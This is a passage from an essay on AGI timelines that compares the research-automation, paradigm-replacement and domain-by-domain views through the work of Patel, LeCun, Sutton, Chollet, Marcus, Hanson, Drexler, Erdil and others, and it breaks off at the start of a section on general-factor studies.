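Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, reaches a similar conclusion without a growth model. In 2023 language models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers, and by late 2026 AI had solved a Millennium Prize problem. Patel attributes this to the fact that computers can check mathematical answers, so developers can give a model thousands of rounds of practice. The same is true of competitive programming, where AI also went from worse than most people to better than the best within a few years. Patel thinks AI research has the same properties.

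One objection is that AI has been much better at proofs than at inventing new theories or asking important questions. Patel replies that this matters less in AI research. Mathematicians want understanding, whereas AI companies mostly want to know whether a new recipe trains a better model. Many advances also come from persistence and from combining known ideas. Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher, has argued to Patel that people could have invented the transformer two years earlier.

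Once AI matches the best researchers, the quantity of work it can do would add to the effect. Patel estimates that each automated researcher would do about 50 times as much in a week as a person. One that worked ten times faster than a person, for all 168 hours of the week instead of 40, would do 42 times as much, so the estimate is roughly right for thinking and coding, though it doesn't apply to time spent waiting for a training run.

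Paul Christiano co-invented a widely used method for training models on human feedback and sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board. In lectures in November 2026, he argued that capabilities will probably rise much faster within a year or two, as AI begins to automate AI research the way it has already automated mathematics. That could soon lead to billions of AI agents that think much faster than people and are better than the best humans at almost everything. On this account, automation raises both the quantity and the quality of research labour, whereas hiring more people mainly raises the quantity.

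How well the comparison holds depends on the kind of research.

| Part of AI research | How to check the result | What limits practice |
|---|---|---|
| Making code run faster | Compare the outputs and time them | Very little |
| Improving how a small model trains | Measure its loss on text kept out of training | A modest amount of compute |
| Finding out whether the improvement works in a huge model | Train the huge model | Months on scarce chips |
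| Making a model better at long, open-ended work | Ask experts | Slow and inconsistent judgements |
| Choosing a research direction | See where it leads | Few examples and no agreed score |

The first two are a lot like mathematics, but the third is very different. The compute behind Grok 4, about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, is enough for one full-size run or 500,000 experiments of 10²¹ FLOP each. An AI could therefore get plenty of practice on small models but very little on large ones. Small experiments can also mislead. The transformer's advantage over the older LSTM grew with the size of the run, so a researcher who tested both only at a tiny scale would have underrated the transformer.

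Cindy Wu, one of Patel's critics, objects that most of the work is turning vague goals into measures that a model can't cheat. *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) answers that good measures already exist, such as loss on unseen text, how quickly a model masters an unfamiliar video game, and whether a model trained only on text from before 1700 can work out general relativity. Patel also cites a study, done with the Princeton student Jerry Han, of public datasets and model designs from 2019 to 2026. Better data explained more of the improvement in pretraining than better designs did, and most of the improvement in data came from filtering text and generating synthetic text. Machine-learning researchers can do both without expertise in other fields.

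The study is good evidence that much of the work on pretraining suits automation. It is weaker evidence about the later stages of training, where the aim may be sound legal advice and a lower loss is little help. Naam makes the related point in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that tests a computer can mark favour clear-cut tasks over the messiness of real work, even in computer science. AI companies could partly solve this problem if judgement learned on thousands of small experiments carried over to large ones. Human researchers rely on this too, because they also see very few full-size runs.

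### From AI research to everything else

Even if AI masters AI research, it still has to produce AI that is good at other things. Patel expects that it will, mainly because learning methods are general. Researchers invented the transformer for translation, but it also works for predicting text and generating images. They developed reasoning models on school mathematics and simple code, and those models are now useful in many other fields. GPT-6 can't edit Patel's videos, but it does nearly everything better than GPT-3 did. Patel expects automated researchers to make as much progress in a single year as there was between those two models.

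The economist Robin Hanson is sceptical. In *How Low-Dimensional Is Intelligence?*, on Overcoming Bias, he argues that a country that trained its people mainly in mathematics wouldn't get rich, because too little of that skill carries over to other jobs. AI might likewise need a lot of separate work in each field. Automated researchers could do some of that work, and Patel expects them to build tens of thousands of times more training environments than exist today. But they can't write down unrecorded knowledge of how a hospital or a factory runs, and faster research inside an AI company wouldn't do much to speed up collecting it.

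## The view that language models will have to be replaced

Several well-known researchers, including two winners of the Turing Award, the highest honour in computing, believe that language models lack something AGI requires. If they are right, more compute and faster research would both help less. They disagree about what is missing, so a result that undermines one of their arguments may not affect another.

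Some researchers who hold this view blame the architecture, or the design of the network. Others blame the training objective, which is what training rewards, such as predicting the next token. Others reject the whole approach, including where the data comes from and how learning stops when training does. All of them are predicting a break from the recent record. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* finds little hard evidence that scaling will stop working soon.

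### LeCun's case against predicting every detail

Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks and left Meta, where he was chief AI scientist, in November 2025. He mainly objects to training models to predict raw data. This works for text because a vocabulary has a limited number of tokens, so a model can give each one a probability. Video is much harder to predict this way. In a September 2026 lecture, reproduced in Chinese in Leiphone's *Yann LeCun 万字演讲*, LeCun gave the example of a camera pointing at the corner of a room. The next frame depends on whether someone is about to walk in, which the current frame doesn't show. A model that has to predict every pixel uses much of its capacity on details that nobody could predict.

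LeCun also argues that text contains too little information. By his estimate, all the public text on the internet comes to about 30 trillion tokens, or roughly 10¹⁴ bytes, which would take a person 400,000 years to read. A child's two optic nerves have about 2 million fibres in total, and each carries about one byte a second. A four-year-old who has been awake for 16,000 hours has therefore received 2 million × 16,000 × 3,600, or about 1.2 × 10¹⁴ bytes. (Leiphone prints 60,000 hours, but four years contain only about 35,000.)

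This comparison is weaker than it looks. Most of what a child sees in one second repeats what they saw the second before, whereas text is a compressed record of what people thought worth writing down. People who are blind from birth receive far less sensory data but grow up just as intelligent.

LeCun accepts that language models are useful. In Seoul on 12 October 2026, he said that the present method excels at tasks with predictable sequences, such as coding and mathematics (The Korea Times, *AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model*, 2026). He also accepts that language models capture the knowledge in text, images and video well (Jo, *Yann LeCun sees Korea edge in AI’s shift to physical world*, 2026). But he thinks they lack a reliable understanding of cause and effect in the physical world, and that this is why AI can prove theorems while robots struggle with chores that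 a ten-year-old can do without training.

That is a large concession. If AGI only has to match people at cognitive tasks, a system could qualify without being able to do physical tasks such as clearing a table. And if AI research is mostly coding and mathematics, language models could automate much of it and then help to invent their own replacement. LeCun answers that a system acting in the digital world also has to predict the consequences of its actions. Supporters of world models suspect that language models fail at long projects, such as launching a product in a new market, because they lack this ability. But the main results for world models so far come from video, robots and simulations, so this is still a guess.

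### How JEPA works

LeCun's remedy is the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. It predicts an abstract summary of missing data, called a representation, instead of the data itself. JEPA is meant to supply the world model in a larger design. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* describes the design's six modules, including one that scores outcomes and one that proposes actions.

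The best-documented version is a video model from Meta, which Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, trained as follows:

1. Software cuts a video into small patches and hides some of them.
2. A network called the encoder turns the visible patches into lists of numbers, which form the representation.
3. Another network, the predictor, estimates the representation of the hidden patches.
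4. A copy of the encoder, which sees the whole video, supplies the target. Training adjusts the encoder and the predictor to bring the estimate closer to it.

If the encoder in this setup gave every video the same representation, the predictor would always be right but would have learned nothing. To prevent this, Assran and colleagues set the copy's weights to a slow-moving average of the encoder's recent weights instead of training the copy directly.

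The objective does not require the representation to include the position of every leaf on a tree, so the encoder can drop such details and keep the path of a moving object, which is useful and predictable.

Meta trained the encoder on more than a million hours of video. The team then froze it and trained a new predictor on under 62 hours of video of a robot arm, together with records of the arm's movements. The new predictor estimates how the representation of a scene will change after a given movement. To choose a movement, a person supplies a photograph of the desired result, and the software looks for the movement *a* that minimises

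‖P(a, s, z) − z_goal‖

- z is the representation of what the camera sees now, and s is the current position of the arm.
- P(a, s, z) is the predicted representation after the movement.
- z_goal is the representation of the photograph.

The software samples 800 possible movements, finds the ones with the best predicted results, samples again near those, and repeats this for ten rounds. The arm makes the chosen movement, the camera takes a new picture, and the process starts again.

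### Robots, mazes and AMI Labs

Assran and colleagues tested the system on robot arms in two labs that do not appear in the training data, with ten attempts per task in each lab. They compared it with Octo, a model that imitates human operators.

| Task | Octo | V-JEPA 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Move the arm to a given point | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 15% | 65% |
| Grasp a box | 0% | 25% |
| Move the arm while holding a cup | 15% | 75% |
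| Move the arm while holding a box | 70% | 75% |
| Pick up a cup and put it elsewhere | 15% | 80% |
| Pick up a box and put it elsewhere | 10% | 65% |

Oddly, V-JEPA 2 did better at picking up and placing an object than at just grasping it. The percentages are noisy because they come from twenty attempts, but people also gave the system extra help with pick-and-place by showing it photographs of two intermediate steps. The researchers also had to try several camera positions by hand before they found one that worked.

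A comparison with Cosmos, a model from Nvidia that predicts by generating video, bears more directly on LeCun's argument. Cosmos took four minutes to choose each movement, compared with 16 seconds for V-JEPA 2, and never completed a pick-and-place task. This is decent evidence that abstract prediction suits planning better than generating pixels does. However, Assran and colleagues believed theirs was the first reported attempt to control a robot with Cosmos, so others might get better results with it.

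Newer work tries to remove the need for intermediate photographs. *H-JEPA* (Zhang, Terver and colleagues, 2026) stacks several JEPAs, each of which predicts twice as far ahead per step as the one below. The top level plans a rough route to the goal, and its predictions become subgoals for the level below. In a simulated maze, the higher levels tracked a four-legged robot's location but not the exact position of its legs. Three levels raised the success rate from 18% to 73% and used less compute for planning. A fourth level lowered it to 63%, and in a simulated block-pushing task even the third level reduced performance, probably because the recordings were too short to train it properly.

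World models have limits too. In November 2026 LeCun, Randall Balestriero and Kerda Varaku considered a boat pushed off course by an unknown current. Infobae's *Más allá de ChatGPT* (2026) describes their proof that a world model trained only on what happened, however much data it has, can't work out where the boat would have ended up on another heading in the same current. Their remedy is to combine the observed outcome with the model's predictions for different actions. Roughly speaking, the gap between the predicted and actual positions shows what the current did. In four physics simulators, this raised the share of variation that the model could explain from 38–46% to 86–96%.

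LeCun's company, AMI Labs, raised $1.03 billion in March 2026, when it was less than three months old, according to Bloomberg's *Yann LeCun’s New AI Startup Raises $1 Billion in Seed Funding* (2026). That would cover about ten days of Anthropic's compute and infrastructure spending in the third quarter of 2026. LeCun has given no firm date for the company's first world model, according to The News International's *Yann LeCun’s ‘world model’ AI vision challenges LLM road to superintelligence*.

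Other companies use the term "world model" without sharing LeCun's objection to generative models. Leiphone lists video generators such as Sora and Genie, World Labs' 3D scenes, and Nvidia's physics simulations. A breakthrough in any of these would support the idea that AI needs to model the physical world, but it would count against his claim that generative models are the wrong way to do it.

### Learning from experience

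Richard Sutton and David Silver, who led the AlphaGo project, think the main problem is where a model's knowledge comes from. Silver argues, according to Physics World, that giving AI existing human knowledge doesn't show how it can learn to solve problems for itself. Sutton sees this as another example of the bitter lesson, with human text as one more kind of hand-supplied knowledge. According to The Decoder, he thinks the main fault of today's systems is that they can't learn continually. New training tends to overwrite what a network already knows, a problem called catastrophic forgetting, and the network also gets worse at learning over time.

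*Welcome to the Era of Experience*, a 2025 paper by Silver and Sutton, divides recent AI into eras. It places AlphaGo in the era of simulation and GPT-3 in the era of human data. According to TechRepublic's *Is 'The Era of Experience' Upon Us?*, the era of experience began in 2024 with AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that learned mathematics by interacting with a program that checks proofs. Silver and Sutton expect experience eventually to "dwarf the scale of human data used in today's systems" (quoted in VentureBeat).

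An AI fitness coach built on these principles would follow one person for years instead of starting afresh with each conversation. It would read data from a watch and take actions through software, as well as exchanging text. Its reward would depend on, for example, the person's resting heart rate rather than on whether a human rater liked its advice. It might also reason about exercise in ways that no human has written down.

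Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks already has some of these features, because the model learns from its own attempts. But the attempts are fairly short, developers choose the tasks, and the weights normally stop changing before customers use the model. The eras also overlap, since AlphaProof started from a pretrained language model.

Sutton's design for an agent that never stops learning is called OaK, short for "options and knowledge". Each weight has its own step size, which determines how much a new experience can change it, and the agent learns the step sizes as well. A weight that stores something reliable could then stay almost fixed while others change quickly, which ought to reduce forgetting. The agent also invents its own abstractions in five steps, which MIT CSAIL lists. For a kitchen robot, they might look like this:

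1. Create a feature, such as a signal that the kettle has boiled.
2. Set a subtask, which is to make that signal come on.
3. Learn an option, meaning a way of behaving that completes the subtask.
4. Learn a model of the option that predicts what the kitchen will be like afterwards.
5. Plan with that model, so that boiling the kettle becomes a single step in making tea.

The robot could then build features out of earlier ones and plan in larger steps. In a May 2026 lecture at MIT, Sutton said the world is too complex for designers to supply such abstractions in advance, according to The Tech (2026). He and his former student Khurram Javed have founded a company, Oak Lab, which they discuss in Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*. In June 2025 he predicted that people would come to see language models as a "momentary fixation", NUS News reported.

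OaK is still mostly a plan. *The Oak Architecture*, Sutton's NeurIPS abstract, outlines the design and points to separate research that contributes to it. Real experience can also be slow to collect. An agent can attempt thousands of proofs overnight, but it would need a year to find out whether a year-long fitness plan works. Even in driving, where feedback is quick, a machine may need far more practice than a person. Waymo's system has covered more than 200 million miles, plus billions more in simulation, according to Transformer, while Florida requires teenagers to practise for 50 hours.

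### Intelligence as efficient learning

François Chollet, who created the ARC benchmarks, has a definition of intelligence that makes this difference in practice time central. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he argued that skill is not intelligence, because enough practice or built-in knowledge can produce skill at almost any fixed task. He defined intelligence as efficiency at acquiring new skills. A simplified version of his formula is:

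intelligence = average over many tasks of G / (P + E)

- G is how much the task requires a system to go beyond the examples it has seen.
- P is the relevant knowledge the system started with.
- E is the relevant experience it has had since.

If two systems start with almost no relevant knowledge, and one reaches a given standard at a new game after 10 rounds while the other needs 10,000, the first scores about a thousand times higher on that task.

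LeCun uses a similar test in the Leiphone lecture, asking how fast a system learns a new task and how wide a range of tasks it can learn quickly. He concludes that AI shouldn't aim to be truly general and that even people aren't, since they can learn only a tiny fraction of all possible tasks.

Chollet's remedy is program search. In the original kind of ARC puzzle, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, each an input and its output, and must produce the output for a new input. A program-search system looks for a short program that turns each example input into its output, then runs that program on the new input. A few examples can be enough, because a short program is unlikely to fit all of them by accident.

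Searching for the right program is difficult because there are so many possible programs. With 100 basic operations, there are 10 billion programs of five steps. Chollet wants a neural network to guide the search by suggesting promising operations. If it narrowed each step to five operations, only 3,125 programs would be left. The system could also save useful code to reuse in later problems. Chollet co-founded a company, Ndea, in 2025 to work on this approach. That year he also said he had cut his estimate of the time until AGI from about ten years to about five, because reasoning models had begun to adapt to unfamiliar problems.

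Language models have moved towards Chollet's method, since they can write a program, test it on the examples and revise it. GPT-6 Astra's scores on ARC-AGI-3 also make it harder to argue that language models can't handle a new game. But the scores don't establish how intelligent Astra is by Chollet's definition, because they don't account for the vast experience that went into its training.

### Neurosymbolic AI

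Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, thinks neural networks fail when a problem differs too much from their training data. In the 1990s he trained a small network to repeat numbers written in binary but showed it only even numbers, which all end in 0. When he gave it an odd number, it changed the final 1 to a 0. A person would have seen that the rule was to copy the number.

Neurosymbolic systems combine neural networks with explicit variables and rules, which a computer can apply exactly. For example, a network might turn a word problem into an equation, which an algebra program would then solve. The rule "copy x" works for every x, including values that never appeared in training. In *The Next Decade in AI* (2020), Marcus proposed combining neurosymbolic systems with a large store of explicit knowledge and models of how the world works.

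In *Game over. AGI is not imminent*, Marcus calls anyone who expects the current paradigm to be close to AGI "delusional". His evidence, all from 2025, includes an Apple paper on the failures of reasoning models, the disappointing release of GPT-5, and the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy's view that AGI was a decade away. Some of this evidence is now less convincing. For example, he cites an exaggerated claim about AI's achievements in mathematics, but within a year AI had solved a Millennium Prize problem.

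Success in mathematics doesn't refute Marcus's proposed alternative, though. AlphaProof pairs a network with a program that applies exact logical rules, so it looks a lot like a neurosymbolic system. People who favour scaling can just as easily describe such a system as a language model with a tool. The two sides would then disagree only about who predicted the approach that works.

### Sutskever's "age of research"

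Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, helped to start the scaling era and thinks it has ended. He describes 2012 to 2020 as an age of research and 2020 to 2025 as an age of scaling. Transformer quotes him as saying that now "it's back to the age of research again, just with big computers".

In a November 2025 interview with Patel, Sutskever said that models generalise dramatically worse than people. He compared two students of competitive programming. One practises for 10,000 hours and becomes one of the best in the world. The other practises for 100 hours, also does very well, and will probably have the better career. He thinks current models resemble the first student, only more so. This would explain why a model can do brilliantly on tests yet, when asked to fix a bug, introduce a new one and later bring back the old one.

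Sutskever hasn't said publicly how he would fix this. He discussed the possibility that people have a better value function, a sense of whether they are on the right track long before they see the final result. He estimated that a system able to learn as well as a person was 5 to 20 years away. Outsiders can assess his diagnosis, but without a published method they have little basis for judging how close he is to a solution.

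### Why a replacement could come suddenly

People who doubt language models often expect slow progress. 박 (2026), in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*, reports LeCun's argument that AI develops gradually in many fields, so a superhuman AI can't suddenly appear and take over. Steven Byrnes, a physicist who works on AI safety, also doubts that language models will lead to AGI, but in *Foom & Doom* (2025) he reaches nearly the opposite conclusion about speed.

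Byrnes argues from the human brain. People invented language, science and industry without examples to copy, so a learning algorithm that can do this must exist. Much of the cortex seems to learn in a similar way whether it handles vision, speech or planning, which suggests the core of the algorithm is fairly simple. The brain also runs on about 20 watts and learns from a few decades of experience. If researchers discovered a comparable algorithm, it might need far less compute and data than today's language models.

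A small group could then make the discovery without a giant data centre. Byrnes guesses that getting from a seemingly irrelevant version to superintelligence would take no more than about 30 person-years of research. A team of 60 could do that in six months. Weaker versions would have little time to spread through the economy, so everyone else would get little warning.

This argument depends heavily on the assumption that the new algorithm is simple. Evolution had hundreds of millions of years to tune the brain's wiring and innate drives, and an algorithm that is simple on paper can still take years to get working. New technologies also tend to perform badly at first, and early versions of this one might need enormous amounts of compute. That would leave more time to notice them, unless people ignored them because language models were still better.

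Even if Byrnes is wrong about the speed, doubting that language models can lead to AGI is mainly a reason to be less certain about when it will arrive, and not necessarily a reason to expect it later. If AGI requires a different algorithm, trends in language models' scores would be very weak evidence of when someone will discover it.

### Which changes would count as a new paradigm

For forecasting, it makes more sense to define a new paradigm by whether the old trends would still apply, though strictly speaking any change to the current recipe could count as one. If developers replaced the transformer with a more efficient network and trained it in the same way, forecasters could keep their method and raise their estimate of algorithmic progress. They would need a new method if most of a system's ability came from a different kind of learning.

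| Change | What it replaces | New paradigm? |
|---|---|---|
| A more efficient network with the same training | Architecture | No |
| A JEPA that handles vision for a language model | Training objective, for one component | No |
| A JEPA-based agent that does most intellectual work better than language models | Training objective and the way the system chooses actions | Yes |
| A language model that uses a proof checker or searches for programs | Nothing, since these are additional tools | No |
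| A language model whose weights keep changing as it works | The separation between training and use | Borderline |
| OaK, or a brain-like algorithm of the kind Byrnes expects | The whole approach | Yes |

A technique proposed as a replacement for language models can still have much in common with them. V-JEPA 2's encoder and predictor are both transformers, and Assran and colleagues found that it improved with more video, a larger encoder and longer training, much as language models improve with scale. They also connected the encoder to a language model, and the combination achieved the best results for its size on several tests of video understanding. LeCun's ideas could therefore succeed as a component of the language models he wants to replace.

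Confusion is most likely in the borderline case where a company adds continual learning to an existing language model. Sutton could say the industry had finally accepted his diagnosis, while Amodei could say scaling had needed only one more ordinary improvement. A forecast that AGI "needs a new paradigm" means little unless the forecaster says whether this would count as one.

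## The view that general ability is assembled domain by domain

People who hold the domain-by-domain view see general ability as a large collection of skills developed separately, so they think any one thing has less influence over when AGI arrives than the other views imply. The scaling view ties the date to one kind of model, the research-first view to one field, and the replacement view to a discovery nobody has made yet.

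### Hanson, Yudkowsky and the value of a few insights

Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued about this in late 2008 in blog posts that fill most of *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). "Foom" is their word for an AI improving itself so quickly that it leaves everyone else behind.

Hanson began with an imaginary company called UberTool, which uses its tools to make better tools and keeps the improvements to itself until it can dominate most industries. He then described Douglas Engelbart, a computing pioneer who had come close to trying this. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to create a rapidly improving set of tools, and by 1968 his team could demonstrate the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. But the team never became radically productive, even at improving its own tools, and it broke up after losing most of its funding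 in the early 1970s. Hanson argued that this was because most tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and the small ones usually come from a large community of builders and users.

He thinks intelligence is similar. In *Debating Yudkowsky* (2011), he cites Doug Lenat, who wrote an early self-improving program called Eurisko. Lenat concluded that AI was held back mainly by a lack of knowledge, because a system that knows more can learn faster. He went on to build Cyc, a huge database of common sense entered by hand.

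Yudkowsky thought a few insights could matter far more. *Hard takeoff* notes that chimpanzees share about 95% of their DNA with people and have broadly similar brains, but four chimpanzees together are not as capable as one human. He took this as weak evidence that a few final changes to a mind's design can make it vastly more capable. He expected a jump of this kind when an AI became able to do AI theory. The change could also be more abrupt in computers, because a successful AI might spread to 5,000 times as much hardware in five minutes, whereas our ancestors took about five million years to grow brains five times larger.

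Hanson attributes the gap between people and chimpanzees to culture. Language and free hands let people pass on what they learned, but small advantages in this ability had little effect until enough knowledge could accumulate. On this account, the gap did not require a great improvement in the brain's design.

Yudkowsky also argued that a self-improving AI should either stall or explode, because steady progress would require diminishing returns of exactly the right strength. In the feedback loop described earlier, that means r must be exactly 1. But if r is slightly below 1, progress slows only gradually rather than stalling.

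Language models support part of each position. One fairly simple design learned a vast range of skills, and a commenter on *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* argues that Hanson's model ruled this out because he expected each skill to need custom engineering. Yet the design is useless without an enormous amount of content, much as Lenat concluded. Hanson was most clearly wrong about how AI would acquire that content, since he expected it to be able to use Cyc's database well before it could learn from ordinary writing.

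### Comprehensive AI Services

Hanson argues that most innovations are small. Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his work on nanotechnology, made a related argument about tasks. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), he proposed that general intelligence could take the form of Comprehensive AI Services, a collection of systems that together can do everything, without one general agent in charge.

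*AI Services (CAIS)* defines a service as something that delivers a bounded result for a task, using bounded resources and time. The definition includes translating a book, even if this is done at a superhuman level and requires detailed knowledge of history and engineering, but excludes pursuing an open-ended goal indefinitely, such as making a company as rich as possible.

The collection can grow because developing new services is itself a service. Suppose a hospital wants software to schedule its operating theatres. One system could work out what the hospital needs, another could build the scheduler, and others could test, monitor and upgrade it. The scheduler would not need to learn anything outside its job, but the collection would have gained an ability.

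Drexler expects services to automate AI research, among other tasks, and he regards this as the most direct path to an intelligence explosion, so he doesn't conclude that progress will be slow. He denies only that an explosion requires a single agent that rewrites itself. Someone who holds the research-first view could accept all of this.

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher whom Hanson quotes in *How Lumpy AI Services?*, agreed that services would probably come first, because structured systems work with less compute. But he expected a single agent to outperform them on most tasks once someone could build one. His reason was that training one network to do a whole job had already beaten structured approaches in vision and language. Hanson replied that people have long overestimated how easy it is to make huge firms and huge unstructured programs work.

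Today's agent systems have features of both designs.

| | Comprehensive AI Services | Today's agent systems |
|---|---|---|
| Learning and doing | Separate | Mostly separate, since weights normally stay fixed during use |
| Large jobs | Split into bounded subtasks | Often split among several agents, with others checking the work |
| Components | Mainly specialised systems | Often copies of one general model with different instructions |
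| Adding an ability | Build a new service | Often just write a new prompt or connect a new tool |
| Goals | Bounded | Usually bounded, but an agent can pursue a loosely defined goal for hours |

Drexler has acknowledged much of this. In *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*, he writes that he had envisioned specialised systems, but language models showed that one general technology could provide many services. He still thinks developers will adapt general models to particular roles, because this makes them cheaper and more reliable. His more recent *Framework for a Hypercapable World* adds that multi-component systems now dominate.

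He is right about how people organise the work, but this gives little support to a slow timeline. If every component is a copy of the same model, a better model can improve all of them on the day it comes out.

### Why Erdil expects the remaining skills to cost more

Ege Erdil, a former Epoch AI researcher who now works at Google DeepMind, bases a different argument for long timelines on Moravec's paradox, the observation that many tasks that are hard for people are easy for computers, and vice versa. In *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (2025), he estimates that computers are billions of times faster than people at arithmetic, about 1,000 times faster at translation, and less than 10 times faster at the kind of multi-step online research that OpenAI's Deep Research does. The gap varies because the brain evolved over a very long time to see, move and cope with a messy environment,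 rather than to do long division. As AI takes over more of what people do, more of its tasks will be ones the brain does efficiently, so its advantage in cost and speed should shrink.

Erdil therefore compares AI's computing power with that of human brains. He assumes that one brain does 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, so 8 billion people have nearly 10²⁵ between them. At the end of 2024, all of Nvidia's data-centre chips could do about 4 × 10²¹, as much as 4 million brains. He estimates that 20 more years of falling prices, with $10 trillion a year of spending, would bring the total to about 10²⁶.

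This is a rough guide at best. Nobody knows how much computation a brain does. Automating remote work also only requires AI to replace the people who do it, so if they are a tenth of humanity, the target falls tenfold. Better software could lower it further. Erdil replied to such points in 2025 that AI companies were earning only about $10,000 a year per top-end chip, roughly the world's average output per person, and that this figure had not grown since ChatGPT came out.

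He also doubts that AI will take over AI research much earlier than other remote work, because a researcher's job includes a lot of messy detail besides writing code and interpreting results. He thinks a shortage of chips for large experiments and of real-world data would hold back even a huge number of automated researchers.

Erdil expects a feedback loop that involves the whole economy. AI would first automate a wide range of work, the resulting growth would pay for more chips and data, and these would improve AI further. Progress would speed up after much of the economy had been automated, whereas in *AI 2027* it speeds up before then. Erdil called his arguments against the earlier speed-up "not very strong" and gave that speed-up about a 10% chance over the following decade.

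Tamay Besiroglu and Erdil, who launched Mechanize together to automate all work, discussed why AGI might take another three decades in an interview with Patel. Matthew Barnett, also formerly of Epoch AI, expected much faster change. He took economic bottlenecks seriously but didn't expect them to last for decades. According to *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast*, Barnett and Erdil disagreed mainly about whether acting independently is a far harder problem than specialised intelligence.

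### The slow spread of each use

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University add another reason to expect gradual change. Their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology" compares AI to electricity and the internet. It separates progress in AI methods from the development of useful products and from the adoption of those products. Organisations have to change how they work before they benefit much. For example, factory owners gained little from replacing steam engines with electric motors until they redesigned their factories around the new technology, which took decades.

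Adoption is especially slow where mistakes are dangerous. A hospital may need to run trials, train staff and settle who is liable before it relies on a new system, and a success at a law firm would do little to shorten that process. *Heretical Thoughts on AI by Eli Dourado* summarises the economist's similar argument that better models will do little for economic growth unless governments also deal with obstacles such as land-use rules, delays to energy and transport projects, and expensive clinical trials.

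But ability can improve quickly even when adoption is slow. A model could match capable people at almost every cognitive task, and so count as AGI by the definition used here, while most hospitals still refused to use it. Slow adoption delays AGI itself only where developers need real use to discover what a job involves or to collect data they can't get any other way. Developers of self-driving cars, for example, had to find unusual situations on real roads.

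### Why there would be no single arrival date

If each field has its own obstacles, AI will reach human level in different fields at different times. Software engineering might come years before nursing management, and there would be no single moment when AI became general. A forecaster can still define AGI and give a date, but under a strict definition that date depends on the slowest fields.

Suppose AGI requires success in 20 fields, and AI has a 90% chance of succeeding in each by a certain year. If the fields are independent, the chance of success in all of them is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. If the same advance decides all of them, the chance is 90%. Two forecasters could therefore agree about every field and still have very different AGI timelines. The domain-by-domain view depends on progress in the fields being fairly independent, which is less likely when they share one broadly trained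 model.

### One model for many fields

*Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, a 2023 essay, uses an example to show why it matters whether tasks are automated separately or with a general model. If automating each task costs $1 trillion, companies would start with the most profitable tasks and might take decades to reach the rest. Suppose instead that a general model costs $999 billion and adapting it to each task costs $1 billion. The first task still costs $1 trillion to automate, but 100 tasks cost about $1.1 trillion instead of $100 trillion, so almost all tasks become affordable to automate soon after the first.

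This is a serious problem for the domain-by-domain view, and it is hard to dismiss because general models have succeeded in so many fields. But the result holds only if adapting the general model to each task is cheap. If the model cost $800 billion and each adaptation $200 billion, 100 tasks would cost $20.8 trillion, and companies would again have to choose which to automate first. Adaptation is likely to be cheap for work that people have written about well, and expensive where important knowledge is unwritten or results take years to appear.

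The essay's guess is that going from a model that can automate a few valuable tasks to one that can automate almost everything would take between 100,000 and 10 billion times as much training compute. If training compute grows 5× a year, that would take roughly 7 to 14 years. This is much faster than automating the economy one task at a time, but slow enough for the order in which fields are automated to matter.

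In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) took AI companies' spending on custom training environments as a sign that AI was still far from learning like a person. He has since moved much closer to the research-first view. If automated researchers build these environments, as he now expects, adaptation would become cheaper even if models generalised no better.

Erdil has moved too, though not as far. His median for full automation is now 2040. In his November 2026 discussion with Kokotajlo, which Patel hosted, he said they mainly disagreed about whether AI could greatly accelerate its own progress, making something like ten years of progress in six months, with a fixed stock of chips and a roughly fixed amount of real-world data. He thinks the evidence is too weak to consider this likely in the next three years.

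Erdil still expects that by the end of 2027, AI will be able to beat any video game on Steam, the largest online store for PC games, and robots will be able to fold laundry at about human speed. Progress on that scale in both games and housework would fit his view that abilities will broaden as compute and data keep growing. It would be hard to reconcile with the idea that every skill needs a long separate effort.

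Kokotajlo replied that weaknesses such as needing too much data would disappear soon after AI had automated AI research. This is a good answer to some of Erdil's concerns. A new employee can learn how a factory runs in a few months without a prepared dataset, so an AI that learned as efficiently could do the same and share what it learned with every other copy. It would still need access to the factory, and it couldn't speed up a clinical trial. But if automated researchers can produce such a learner, most fields would stop needing separate research programmes, and the domain-by-domain view would be much less useful for predicting when AGI arrives.

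## Do AI abilities rise together across domains?

In the example of 20 fields, the chance of AGI by a given year was 12% if the fields were independent and 90% if one advance decided them all. Test scores give some evidence about which case is more realistic. A single trend can be used to forecast when AGI will arrive if one general factor lies behind every ability, but if each ability has its own causes, the date depends on the slowest one.

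### Finding a general factor

A general factor is a single dimension that accounts for most of the differences between models' scores across many tests. Researchers often look for one with principal component analysis, which finds the one number per model that best summarises its scores.

| Model | Maths | Coding | Law | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 50 | 30 | 37 |
| B | 50 | 30 | 50 | 43 |
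| C | 70 | 70 | 90 | 77 |
| D | 90 | 90 | 70 | 83 |

The average on every test is 60, so someone who knew nothing about the models might guess 60 for every score. The squares of the twelve errors add up to 6,000. Guessing each model's own average instead reduces the total to about 1,070. One number per model therefore explains 82% of the variance, the standard measure of how much the scores differ.

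Principal component analysis gives each test a weight, choosing the weights that explain the most variance in the scores. Here the best weights are almost equal, so the first component is close to a plain average and also explains 82% of the variance. The second component, which describes the variation left over, is the coding score minus the law score and explains another 13%. The first component counts as a general factor if it explains much of the variance and all its weights have the same sign, because a model with a high value then tends to do well on all the tests.

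### What the studies found

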